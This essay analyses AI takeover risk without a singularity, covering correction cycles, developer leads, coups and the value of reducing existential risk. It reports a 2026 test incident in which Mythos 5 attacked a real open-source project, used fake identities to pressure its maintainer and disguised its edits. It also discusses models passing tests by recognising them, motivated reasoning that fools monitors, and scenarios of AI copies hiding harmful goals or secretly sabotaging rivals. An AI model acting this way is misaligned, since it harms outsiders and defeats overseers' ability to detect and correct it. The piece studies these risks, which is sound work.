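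Defenders of the book had complained that critics misrepresented Yudkowsky and Soares, who consider today's safety work insufficient but not irrelevant. William MacAskill, another critic, asked how anyone could be so confident that it will be insufficient. Before superintelligence arrives, people could do research with the help of AI of roughly human ability, and could gain time by keeping untrusted systems under tight control or making deals with them. Such preparation can make catastrophe less likely even if it does not guarantee success. MacAskill expects AI to speed up its own development enormously, so his reply does not depend on slow growth.

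Another example with invented numbers combines the two reasons for expecting few useful chances. Suppose each round of correction removes a tenth of the remaining dangerous faults that people can see in weaker systems. The table gives the percentage of all dangerous faults that would remain when AI became strong enough for a fault to be fatal.

| Share of dangerous faults that appear in weaker systems | Faults left after 4 rounds | Faults left after 20 rounds |
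|---|---|---|
| All of them | 66% | 12% |
| Half | 83% | 56% |
| One in ten | 97% | 91% |

If every fault appears early, slower growth helps a lot. If only one in ten does, sixteen extra rounds make almost no difference, so someone can reject the singularity hypothesis and still expect people to be badly unprepared. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect claim that something like the bottom row is true and that the remaining faults are almost certain to be fatal. Collier and MacAskill can accept that some faults will appear only late and still deny both claims. The dispute is therefore mostly about how well lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones, and arguments about growth curves cannot settle it.

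### The July 2026 incident

Events in 2026 provide some evidence about how well lessons carry over. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It deliberately allowed them to use the internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, an agent took action against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

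In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. It then created several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, and staff shut down every run within an hour.

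The response looks like ordinary trial and error. AISI began building tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of each test, and checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI no longer gives agents open internet access by default. AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm even if the models in it don't behave as expected. According to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic also reported slowing down their reinforcement learning to improve safety after this and similar incidents.

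The incident also shows how AI progress can make a safeguard inadequate without an intelligence explosion. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. It adds that in several cases an attack failed only because people were vigilant, and that no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

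### Whether the newer models were safer

In October AISI's researchers tested whether other models would behave in the same way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a clearly stated target. They started each model with a summary of attempts that had already failed, and counted how often it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

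| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |

Within about three months of the incident, Anthropic had newer models that almost never attacked. This looks like a successful correction, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models had better goals or were better at recognising a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2 percent of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about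 which explanation was right. If the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test, their results are weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere. Developers would then learn less from each round of correction as models became better at recognising tests.

The OpenAI figures went the other way and come closer to what Harms described. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code. But its reasoning, which AISI could read, showed that it usually held back because it expected practical obstacles, and seldom because the attack would be harmful or outside the task. The next two models tried it in 7 and 32 percent of runs, so GPT-5.5's good behaviour was a poor guide to what stronger models would do.

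GPT-6 Astra's figure may not show how it would behave on the real internet, because in 89 percent of its runs its reasoning described the results it was receiving as fabricated. The example also partly supports Collier, because the weaker system, GPT-5.5, provided a useful warning to anyone who looked at its reasons as well as its actions.

Reading a model's reasons is not always enough, however. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 in a simulated copy of the July incident and added up to sixteen statements to the summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The more statements they added, the more often Mythos 5 agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When they let it carry on with the task instead, it continued the attack in every run, even with all sixteen statements.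 Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped it in all but 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would hurt real people. A company that tested its models by questioning them would have been misled about how all six behave.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of a trap, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found favoured continuing the attack. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. Motivated reasoning makes faults harder to notice as well as harder to fix. In a separate incident, Anthropic found that one of its automated monitors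 would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

### How long a correction takes

The six months assumed in the earlier example is within the range of recent experience. AISI caught the July behaviour after three days. Anthropic took much longer to find a January 2026 incident in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first search of about 141,000 records missed it and the company found it only in August, about seven months later. Anthropic then searched some 481 million records and found no other case as severe. Another fault went unnoticed for even longer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name, notes that Anthropic disclosed an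 eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous uses.

If every correction took eleven months, doubling every 3.6 months would leave only two rounds in the example instead of four.

People can act faster once they have decided that a model should not be in use. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). A government can therefore take a model out of use within days if the developer runs it on its own computers and obeys. It could not recall a model that people had already downloaded. The return of the two models is also not evidence that anyone had corrected a fault in them.

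Deciding that a model is dangerous is harder. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, partly because of its experience with earlier models. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. If they did, experience with earlier models would be much less reassuring.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic claimed, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods in use would detect a higher risk.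 Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so a fuller investigation might have left them more or less worried.

Cotra makes the same complaint about the whole field. There are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI would try to undermine human control, and when a model does well on a company's alignment tests, it is hard to know whether training just taught it to pass them. It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a warning threshold that a company set in advance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

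The METR reviewers' judgment matters for the one-shot argument because limited ability is a form of safety that disappears as AI improves, whether growth is fast or slow. Slower growth gives people more time to replace it with a better safeguard. In the earlier example, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, slowing AI to a third of its pace would raise the number of corrections from four to twelve. Cutting the time for each correction from six months to two would do the same, and evaluators could work on that without anyone agreeing to slow down. Neither change would do much about faults that appear only when a model does not detect that it is being tested, so those would need better tests as well as more time.

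## Whether one AI system or group could still take over alone

A singularity would give one AI system or group a huge lead over every rival and abilities that no human defence could match. Without a singularity, a system or group trying to take over alone would have to get both in some other way.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose two developers follow the same growth curve, with the rival L months behind. If A(t) is the leader's capability after t months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

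R = A(t) / A(t − L)

If capability doubles every d months, A(t) is proportional to 2^(t/d), and the ratio works out as 2^(L/d). The date t has dropped out, so the leader stays ahead by the same factor for as long as the growth lasts. The hyperbola in the previous section's example, which would reach infinity at month 18, behaves differently. The leader's capability is proportional to 1/(18 − t) and the capability of a rival six months behind to 1/(18 − t + 6), so the ratio is

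R = (18 − t + 6) / (18 − t)

This keeps rising, because the six months in the numerator matter more and more as the time left runs out.

| How AI grows | Leader's advantage over a rival six months behind |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 18 months | 1.26 times, at any date |
| Doubles every 3.6 months | 3.2 times, at any date |
| Hyperbola, at month 12 | 2 times |
| Hyperbola, at month 17 | 7 times |
| Hyperbola, at month 17.9 | 61 times |

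For the first fifteen months, the leader has a smaller advantage under hyperbolic growth than it would if capability doubled every 3.6 months. After that its advantage is larger, and near the singularity even a tiny lead becomes overwhelming. Twenty-four minutes before the singularity, the leader would be 61 times as capable as a rival one day behind. If capability doubled every 3.6 months, a one-day lead would always make the leader about 0.6 percent more capable.

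The objections about growth most weaken the case that one AI system or group could take over alone. Believing that the first project to reach a certain point would rule the world, however close its rivals were, required something like hyperbolic growth to justify it.

Large leads are still possible without a singularity. If Ord's minimum length for a round of self-improvement were one month and each round doubled capability, a six-month lead would make the leader 64 times as capable as its rival, about the same ratio as the hyperbola gives at month 17.9. But as capability levelled off near a ceiling, the rival would catch up, so the leader would have to use its advantage before then.

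Exponential growth also keeps a lead constant only if both developers grow at the same rate. If the leader doubled every 3.6 months and the rival every 7.2, the ratio between them would double every 7.2 months and grow 32-fold in three years. That could happen if the leader kept its best models for its own research and the rival had only weaker ones.

At the recent pace, a six-month lead would be valuable to a company, but it is hard to see how the company could use it to defeat the rest of the world. Kinniment and colleagues put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. On the same trend, a rival six months behind would be at about eight and a half hours.

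### How close the leading developers are

Events in late 2026 suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI are close in capability. On 23 November both published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, about four hours apart, according to a Chinese news report by 张 (2026), *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. The theorem, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP, means that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications can compute certain polynomials. The proofs share some ideas but differ at important steps.

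On 26 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain hard problems, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

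These coincidences count against a gap of many months between the two companies, at least in mathematics. They are weaker evidence than they look, because a publication date does not show when a company found its result. OpenAI published its proof only four hours after Anthropic, so it presumably had one ready, and either company could have held its proof for weeks. The results also come from unreleased models, so outsiders learn what those models can do only when a company announces something, and a company with a decisive lead might prefer to keep quiet.

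Even an evaluator with special access can reveal little of what it learns. Anthropic told METR that its redactions to the October assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." If so, any lead consists partly of secrets, so outsiders cannot measure it and a single spy could end it by stealing them.

A close race between two companies does not protect everyone else. For a time, two companies knew how to attack cryptography that much of the world relied on, while most governments and businesses did not.

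### Dominating the world with a modest lead

Thorstad argues that anyone who expects powerful AI to emerge slowly must do more to show that it could form a singleton. Bostrom accepts that slower emergence gives other projects more time to compete for power and people more time to learn about the technology and respond.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo assumed for the sake of argument that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, with steady growth spread among many competing projects, but would happen ten to a hundred times faster. He argued from historical cases that if a technological lead of about thirty years could decide a war at the old pace, a lead of four months to three years could decide one at the new pace.

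The argument that a short lead could let one group take over works best if AI speeds up progress by a constant factor. At Ord's tenfold pace, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old rate. But the leader gets the full benefit only if everything needed to win a war speeds up too. AI might design a better drone in a week, but the army would still need factories, raw materials and months of production. Thorstad's bottleneck objection is much stronger against the step from faster research to military advantage than against faster research itself.

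The trailing projects could also unite against the leader. They might not manage it, since the second- to tenth-strongest countries rarely unite against the strongest. But a government that believed, rightly or wrongly, that a six-month lead would be decisive would have a strong reason to steal the leader's models, sabotage its data centres or even start a war before the leader could use its advantage.

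A country might also come to dominate without fighting. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers how one country's economic lead could widen. The American economy is now about eight times the size of the British one, and would stay so if both grew exponentially at the same rate. But AI and robots could let a country turn its output directly into more labour, which would produce more output. Growth could then become hyperbolic, with larger economies growing faster than smaller ones.

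As an invented example, suppose one trading bloc produces 60 percent of world output and the rest of the world, which trades among itself, produces 40 percent. Each economy grows hyperbolically, at a rate set by its own size. When the larger bloc is 90 percent of the way to the date when its output would become infinite, it has 86 percent of world output, and at 99 percent of the way it has 98 percent.

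One objection Davidson considers is that, because countries trade, a would-be leader has to start with more than half of world output, or the others could form a larger bloc and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, but Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be costly. But a country that expected to double its output every year might accept a brief setback.

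Davidson is most convinced by the objection that followers can copy the leader. The leader has to make each discovery, while others can buy the product and take it apart, steal the design or learn from what the leader publishes. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving American training techniques. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by telling foreign factories how to build robots, which would put the robots abroad. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world only if it made a well-coordinated effort to stop this copying. In the likeliest version, a group of allies would extend today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

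Copying might become harder once AI does most of the research, because fewer people would know anything worth stealing. A smaller country with a long enough lead might then pull ahead too. But if progress in AI software levelled off while the world spent years building factories and robots, the followers would have time to catch up.

The economic route does not require a singularity in intelligence, but it does require output to grow faster and faster, because if growth stays exponential, every country keeps its share. Davidson notes that output would eventually have to double every couple of years, and that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth that much. The route also leads to dominance by a country or an alliance rather than by a single AI system. Davidson thinks a single company is less likely to outgrow everyone else, though still "strikingly plausible."

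### When attack is easier than defence

A takeover might not require a general lead. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argued that an AI needs only one offensive ability strong enough to overcome humanity's defences, and enough practical skill to exploit the result. People who assume a very fast takeoff take such an advantage for granted, because the AI would then be better at everything. Sotala's example without a fast takeoff is an AI good enough at biological warfare to overwhelm the defenders but only moderately good at logistics and production.

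One AI system or group might need only a small edge to take over if attacking is easier than defending. Sotala cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who observes that attackers adopt new technology sooner than defenders and are not held back by laws or bureaucracy. Defenders also have to succeed every time, while an attacker has to succeed only once. Whether intelligence hits diminishing returns soon after the human level could then matter much less than in Bostrom's argument. But Schneier adds that society still usually wins, because attackers have not been able to do enough damage to destroy it.

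Sotala also gives reasons why takeover would be harder than destruction. An AI that wiped out civilisation while it still depended on power stations run by people would soon run out of electricity, so it would need the ability to rebuild. Any indiscriminate attack on the human economy would also hurt an AI that relied on it. The difficulty also depends on the AI's goals. An AI that cared only about calculating digits of pi might accept any number of deaths, while one that cared about the happiness of people now alive would have to find a gentler method, which would probably take more skill.

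These restraints could fail. An AI that expected people to shut it down might attack even without knowing whether it could rebuild. In a comment on Sotala's post, Vadim Kosoy points out that as people automate more of the infrastructure, an AI will find it easier to survive without them and will have more systems to attack. So the ability needed for a takeover could decline even if AI stopped improving.

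Sotala's argument refutes the claim that only a superintelligence could take over, but it does not show that any particular AI will have a decisive ability, or why only one system would have it. If a skill emerges gradually, several developers will probably reach it at about the same time, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with cryptography.

### Several AI systems at once

AlexMennen concluded in 2017 that without an intelligence explosion, AI systems would probably gain a decisive advantage over people more slowly, so several could do so without gaining one over each other. A commenter had pointed out that if progress stalled near the human level, companies would sell many such systems all over the world for different purposes. The result would be a world with many powers, some of them machines, and no singleton.

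If a million copies of one model shared a goal and could coordinate, they might act as one power even if none of them were especially intelligent. This is the most plausible way for a single AI to take over with only ordinary abilities. It would not need a lead over other AI systems if those systems stayed out of the way, but its copies would all need to have the same harmful goal and hide it until enough of them were in useful positions. A rival company's separately trained model might notice what the copies were doing.

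Having several AI systems could also make an early attack more likely. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018), which summarizes a longer paper, describes two systems that could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has a reason to act when its chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim. In another of Sotala's scenarios, many weak, unaligned systems attack in desperation, and society contains them only after they have done catastrophic damage.

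The main danger from a single dominant AI system is that it waits to attempt a takeover until it is sure to win. Failed attempts are more likely when many systems compete. These could kill many people, but they would also make the survivors aware of the danger. AlexMennen expected methods of containing AI to be more useful if there is no intelligence explosion.

People could also gradually give AI control. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) counts this as one of four ways AI could gain a decisive advantage, and notes that it could combine with the others. For example, an AI that already ran much of the economy might find a way to become far more powerful. An AI might not need to escape confinement. In another of Sotala's scenarios, a company follows its AI adviser because the advice has always been good. The adviser, still officially confined, steers the company into a dominant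 position and secretly sabotages competing AI projects.

That scenario ends with one system in charge, but gradual loss of control usually does not. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence to many competing companies, states and machines. Their argument gives reason to worry about human disempowerment, but little reason to expect a single actor to take over.

### Small groups of people using AI

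Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that advanced AI could help a small group, or even one person, seize power in a country. Anyone who tries this today needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that could do their jobs would make their cooperation unnecessary.

A head of state could take over by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to that person instead of to the law. Someone inside an AI company could do it by building secret loyalties into systems that the army and government later adopt. A small group could also take over if it alone had access to AI that was exceptionally good at planning, designing weapons or hacking, while everyone else had only weaker systems.

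These dangers depend on growth to different degrees. Exclusive access depends on having a lead, so it is much less likely to be decisive without a singularity. Replacing officials requires only AI that can do their work, and it could happen at the present rate of progress. Secret loyalties require little more, as long as the methods for finding hidden goals in a model stay as weak as METR's reviewers found them. Giving up the singularity hypothesis should therefore lower the probability of an AI-enabled coup by less than the probability that one AI will dominate the world through sheer superiority.

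A coup in one country is also much easier than world domination, because the plotters would need to overcome only the opposition at home. But if they took over the country that led in AI, they might go further. Davidson suggests that a small group with obedient AI running the government could force through the ban on sharing technology that a democracy would probably reject, and so try to outgrow the rest of the world.

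A coup of this kind could also give a misaligned AI that had been waiting for power a chance to take over. The plotters would have to trust the AI with weapons and secrets, and they could not easily ask other people to supervise it, since those people might expose the plot.

The danger is real, but much of it would be visible in advance. An army cannot secretly replace its soldiers with AI, and a legislature can require military AI to obey the law over any individual. Wide access to the best models would help prevent a coup by making it harder for one group to gain exclusive use of them, but it would also let more people misuse them in other ways.

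### Whether ordinary abilities would be enough

Besides a lead, a takeover needs abilities that can defeat everyone who resists. Thorstad points out that the singularity hypothesis also accounted for these abilities. Bostrom credits a superintelligence with "cognitive superpowers", such as strategy, social manipulation, hacking and technological research, at a level no person could match. Carlsmith relies instead on more mundane powers, namely hacking, money, coordination, social influence and access to weapons. Thorstad argues that showing how these could lead to an existential catastrophe would take a much more sustained argument, and that Carlsmith does not argue at length that they would suffice by 2070.

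There are good reasons to doubt that one AI system could take over alone. Grace (2022), *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that people are powerful mainly because they belong to societies that accumulate knowledge and divide up work. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle to get a pot of water, while an ordinary American can order drinks from across the ocean. Being a bit more intelligent than everyone else therefore does not give someone the power of a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, still took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century, working on it.

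Grace adds that intelligence alone is seldom enough to win. By one estimate, Americans with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Money, allies and a reputation for honesty matter too, and AI systems may have none of them. If people own the systems and keep what they earn, an AI does not become rich by being good at its job. AI systems should also be compared with people who have the latest AI tools, since those tools could keep the gap in ability small.

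The best reply to Grace's argument is that a developer can copy an AI. A hundred thousand copies would be a workforce the size of the Manhattan Project, without the delays of recruiting and training people. Grace partly anticipates this, guessing that AI would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. Her argument therefore mostly shows that a single mildly superhuman system would not rapidly take over. It is weaker against a large, organised population of AI systems. But such a population would need a great deal of computing power, and people could switch the systems off until they controlled that power.

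Grace also identified an exception that has become important. In mathematics, the hardest problem the best person can solve is usually the hardest that society can solve, so an AI only slightly better than the best mathematician could surpass all of humanity on that measure. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP are an example. 张 reports that the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur thought the advance went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques. Finding a flaw in a cipher is similar, because one idea can defeat a system that thousands of experts have failed to break. So AI might gain a decisive ability in hacking well before its overall power came close to a society's.

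That would still leave it with only part of what a takeover needs. Newsroom America reports that it is still unclear how far success on tasks with checkable answers carries over to other work, and planning a takeover has no such answers. It would involve predicting how governments and armies would react to an unprecedented event, with little opportunity to practise.

Some of these abilities may also have low upper limits. Grace suggests that much better advertising would soon meet much better resistance, and that nobody can predict chaotic systems such as the weather far ahead. In a direct contest, however, an attacker only has to be slightly better than the defender at the decisive moment.

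### The gap between a catastrophe and an existential catastrophe

Thorstad stresses that an existential catastrophe requires much more than an ordinary disaster. Citing Ord, he points to growing agreement that even someone who used every existing nuclear weapon to try to kill everyone would probably fall far short of causing one. An argument that AI could crash markets, manipulate people or fire weapons therefore does not show that it could destroy humanity or permanently limit its future.

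Sotala introduces the term "major strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough to threaten a global catastrophe, which he defines as serious harm on a global scale with at least ten million deaths. An AI, or a group using one, could have this without a decisive strategic advantage. Someone who gives up the singularity hypothesis can therefore keep most of their fear of disasters on this scale while becoming much less confident that one actor could rule the world.

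Estimates of existential risk depend heavily on the step from a disaster to humanity's permanent loss of power. If Thorstad's doubts lowered Carlsmith's probability for that step from 40 to 10 percent, his original estimate of existential risk would fall to about 1.3 percent, but the probability of trillion-dollar damage would not change.

The nuclear comparison has a weakness, however. After a nuclear war, survivors could begin to rebuild, possibly with nobody working to stop them. An AI that sought power could keep acting, adapt to whatever people tried next and interfere with their recovery. It would not have to kill everyone either, since permanent control over the survivors would also count as an existential catastrophe, and conquering people generally takes less destruction than exterminating them.

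This reply shows that an intelligent enemy could be worse than an equally destructive weapon, but not that the enemy would win. To make its control permanent, the AI would have to keep its computers running, defeat later rebellions and hold off other AI systems for a very long time. An AI that could do this would be closer to Bostrom's superintelligence than to an AI with the ordinary powers Carlsmith lists, unless people had already handed over most of the economy and the armed forces.

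Sotala describes another way to cross the gap. A catastrophe could weaken governments and make it harder for countries to cooperate or plan ahead. In that turmoil, people might lose control of another AI project, with even worse results. This is plausible, but each further step gives people another chance to recover. A disaster could also frighten governments into restricting AI, so it is unclear whether the first catastrophe would raise or lower the risk of a later one.

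### What the defenders do

Thorstad and those who have replied to his hurdles tend to treat the ability to take over the world as something an AI either has or lacks. Collier objects that this ability depends on the world an AI faces as well as on the AI itself, so it makes no sense to name an IQ at which a system becomes capable of world domination. The same system might succeed against governments that trusted it with their weapons and fail against governments that watched it closely.

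Collier also doubts that intelligence is the limiting factor in most takeover plans. Many takeover stories, including the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, involve inventing new biological technology. The biologists Collier consulted were extremely sceptical that even a very capable AI could do this without many rounds of real experiments, which would take a long time to set up. People could also notice such work. But Collier allows that the biologists may be wrong, and the objection is weaker against hacking or persuasion, which don't require a laboratory.

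Defenders against a takeover will have AI too. A commenter on AlexMennen's post argued that an AI would have to defeat people working with computers, and that without an intelligence explosion it would need a great deal of time and resources to become capable of that. How much the defenders' AI helps depends on whether it is trustworthy. If every government relied on copies of the same model as the attacker, those copies might share its goals or blind spots. Having several independent developers of roughly equal strength would therefore be a safeguard, and a slower takeoff would make this more likely.

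After finding the weaknesses in cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government first, withheld their methods and moved their own switch to newer encryption standards forward to the first half of 2027. Defenders had the advantage that the replacements already existed. But even two of the most capable technology companies, with advance warning, will need months to finish the change, and slower organisations will need longer. Defenders would have had no warning from an AI or a group that meant to use such a discovery.

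## Why the value of reducing existential risk depends on a brief period of danger

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone. He judged the second to be many times worse, because it would also prevent the lives the survivors' descendants could have lived. Humanity might last for millions of years, so most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet.

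Some followers of Parfit have concluded that reducing existential risk is worth vastly more than other good causes, such as relieving poverty. Thorstad calls a strong form of this idea the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best ways available today to reduce existential risk have astronomical value. The thesis is one of the main supports for longtermism, the view that the best actions today are often those that are best for the very long-term future.

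Many people who accept the thesis also think the risk is high. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and the median estimate of human extinction by then at a 2008 Oxford conference was 19 percent. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that a high risk is usually not a reason to value prevention more, because surviving this century gains much less if humanity will probably die out in one of the next few. Reducing a high risk has astronomical value only if the danger will soon be over. A friendly superintelligence is one of the main reasons people give for expecting this, so doubts about the singularity hypothesis also weaken the case for astronomical value.

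### What survival is worth if the risk never falls

Thorstad starts from a model by Ord, which Thomas Adamczewski set out in more detail. Every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. Every century also carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value comes after extinction. The chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

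V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + ... = v(1 − r)/r

If existential risk stays at 20 percent a century, the expected value of the whole future is only that of four centuries like this one, compared with 999 centuries if the risk stays at 0.1 percent.

Suppose someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction f without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survivors get this century, worth v, and the future after it, worth v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. The gain is therefore

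fr × v/r = fv

The level of risk cancels out because a higher risk leaves more to prevent but also makes the expected future shorter. Cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival from 80 to 82 percent, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is 0.1v. Cutting a 0.1 percent risk by a tenth adds only 0.01 percentage points to the chance of survival, but survival is worth a thousand centuries, so the gain is again 0.1v.

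In this model, even removing all of this century's risk is worth only v. That is still enormously valuable, but few people can reduce the risk by more than a tiny fraction. If v is the value of ten billion lives, cutting this century's risk by a trillionth is worth a hundredth of a life. Thorstad suggests lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

One objection is that halving a 20 percent risk is probably harder than halving a 2 percent risk, so it would be fairer to compare reductions in percentage points. But that makes the case for reducing a high risk even weaker, because removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.001 × v/r, which is 0.005v if the risk is 20 percent and 0.5v if it is 0.2 percent.

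Reducing the risk in later centuries as well does not help much. Removing all risk for the next twenty centuries adds 20v, because the full risk returns afterwards. If the risk is 20 percent per century, cutting it by a tenth in every century forever is worth about 0.56v, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45v. Removing all risk forever would have infinite value, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do it.

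### What changes if the danger ends

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilizations pass through a "time of perils" soon after they invent powerful technology. Some destroy themselves, and others learn to limit what they do and become safe. Thorstad turns this into a hypothesis with two numbers: the danger lasts N centuries, and the risk then drops to a much lower level, r_l, and stays there. The safe future is worth v(1 − r_l)/r_l, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

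fv(1 − (1 − r)^N) + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − r_l)/r_l

The term before the plus sign is what people gain during the dangerous centuries, and it is at most fv. The second term is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future. Any astronomical value must come from this second term.

The table uses this formula to give the value of cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth.

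| Centuries of danger (N) | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 | 0.4v | 2.8v | 27v |
| 20 | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |
| The danger never ends | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

The same action is worth 2,000 times as much if the danger ends with this century and leaves a risk of 0.01 percent as it is if the danger never ends. (The prose of *High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper, gives 160v for a later risk of 0.1 percent, but the formula and the paper's own table give 16v for that risk.)

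The length of the danger matters because people have to survive all of it. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same chance on each day of a year. The first should spend a great deal on getting through the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time left.

The level of risk after the dangerous period matters as much as the length of that period. A later risk of 0.01 percent a century gives humanity an average future of about a million years. This risk equals Ord's estimate of the risk from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, so people would have to remove practically all the danger they create themselves to get the risk that low. A later risk of 1 percent a century would be a twentyfold improvement, but it would leave an average future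 of only 10,000 years and a gain of at most 2v.

If the danger is brief, higher risk also no longer lowers the value of prevention. The formula's larger term contains r(1 − r)^(N−1), which rises with r as long as r is below 1/N. If the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01 percent, cutting a 2 percent risk by a tenth is worth about 20v, and cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth 160v. So Thorstad's claim that pessimism lowers the value of prevention depends on the danger lasting, or on measuring the reduction in percentage points rather than as a share of the risk.

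### Why superintelligence matters to the argument

According to Bostrom, a friendly superintelligence could end the danger quickly and almost completely. If it controlled a singleton, it might detect engineered diseases before they spread, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a hostile rival. *High risk, low reward* sets this possibility aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions about AI for one paper. Thorstad's objections to the singularity hypothesis partly address it, since a machine that never becomes vastly more intelligent than people is much less likely to make them safe for a million years.

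An AI needs far more ability to end the danger than to cause a catastrophe. People could lose power to AI systems that are merely cheap, numerous and useful. But to cut a risk of 20 percent to 0.01 percent, an AI would have to make catastrophe 2,000 times less likely and keep it that way through every later change in technology and politics. Giving up the singularity hypothesis therefore weakens the case that AI will end the danger more than the case that AI is dangerous, and prevention is worth least when the risk stays high forever.

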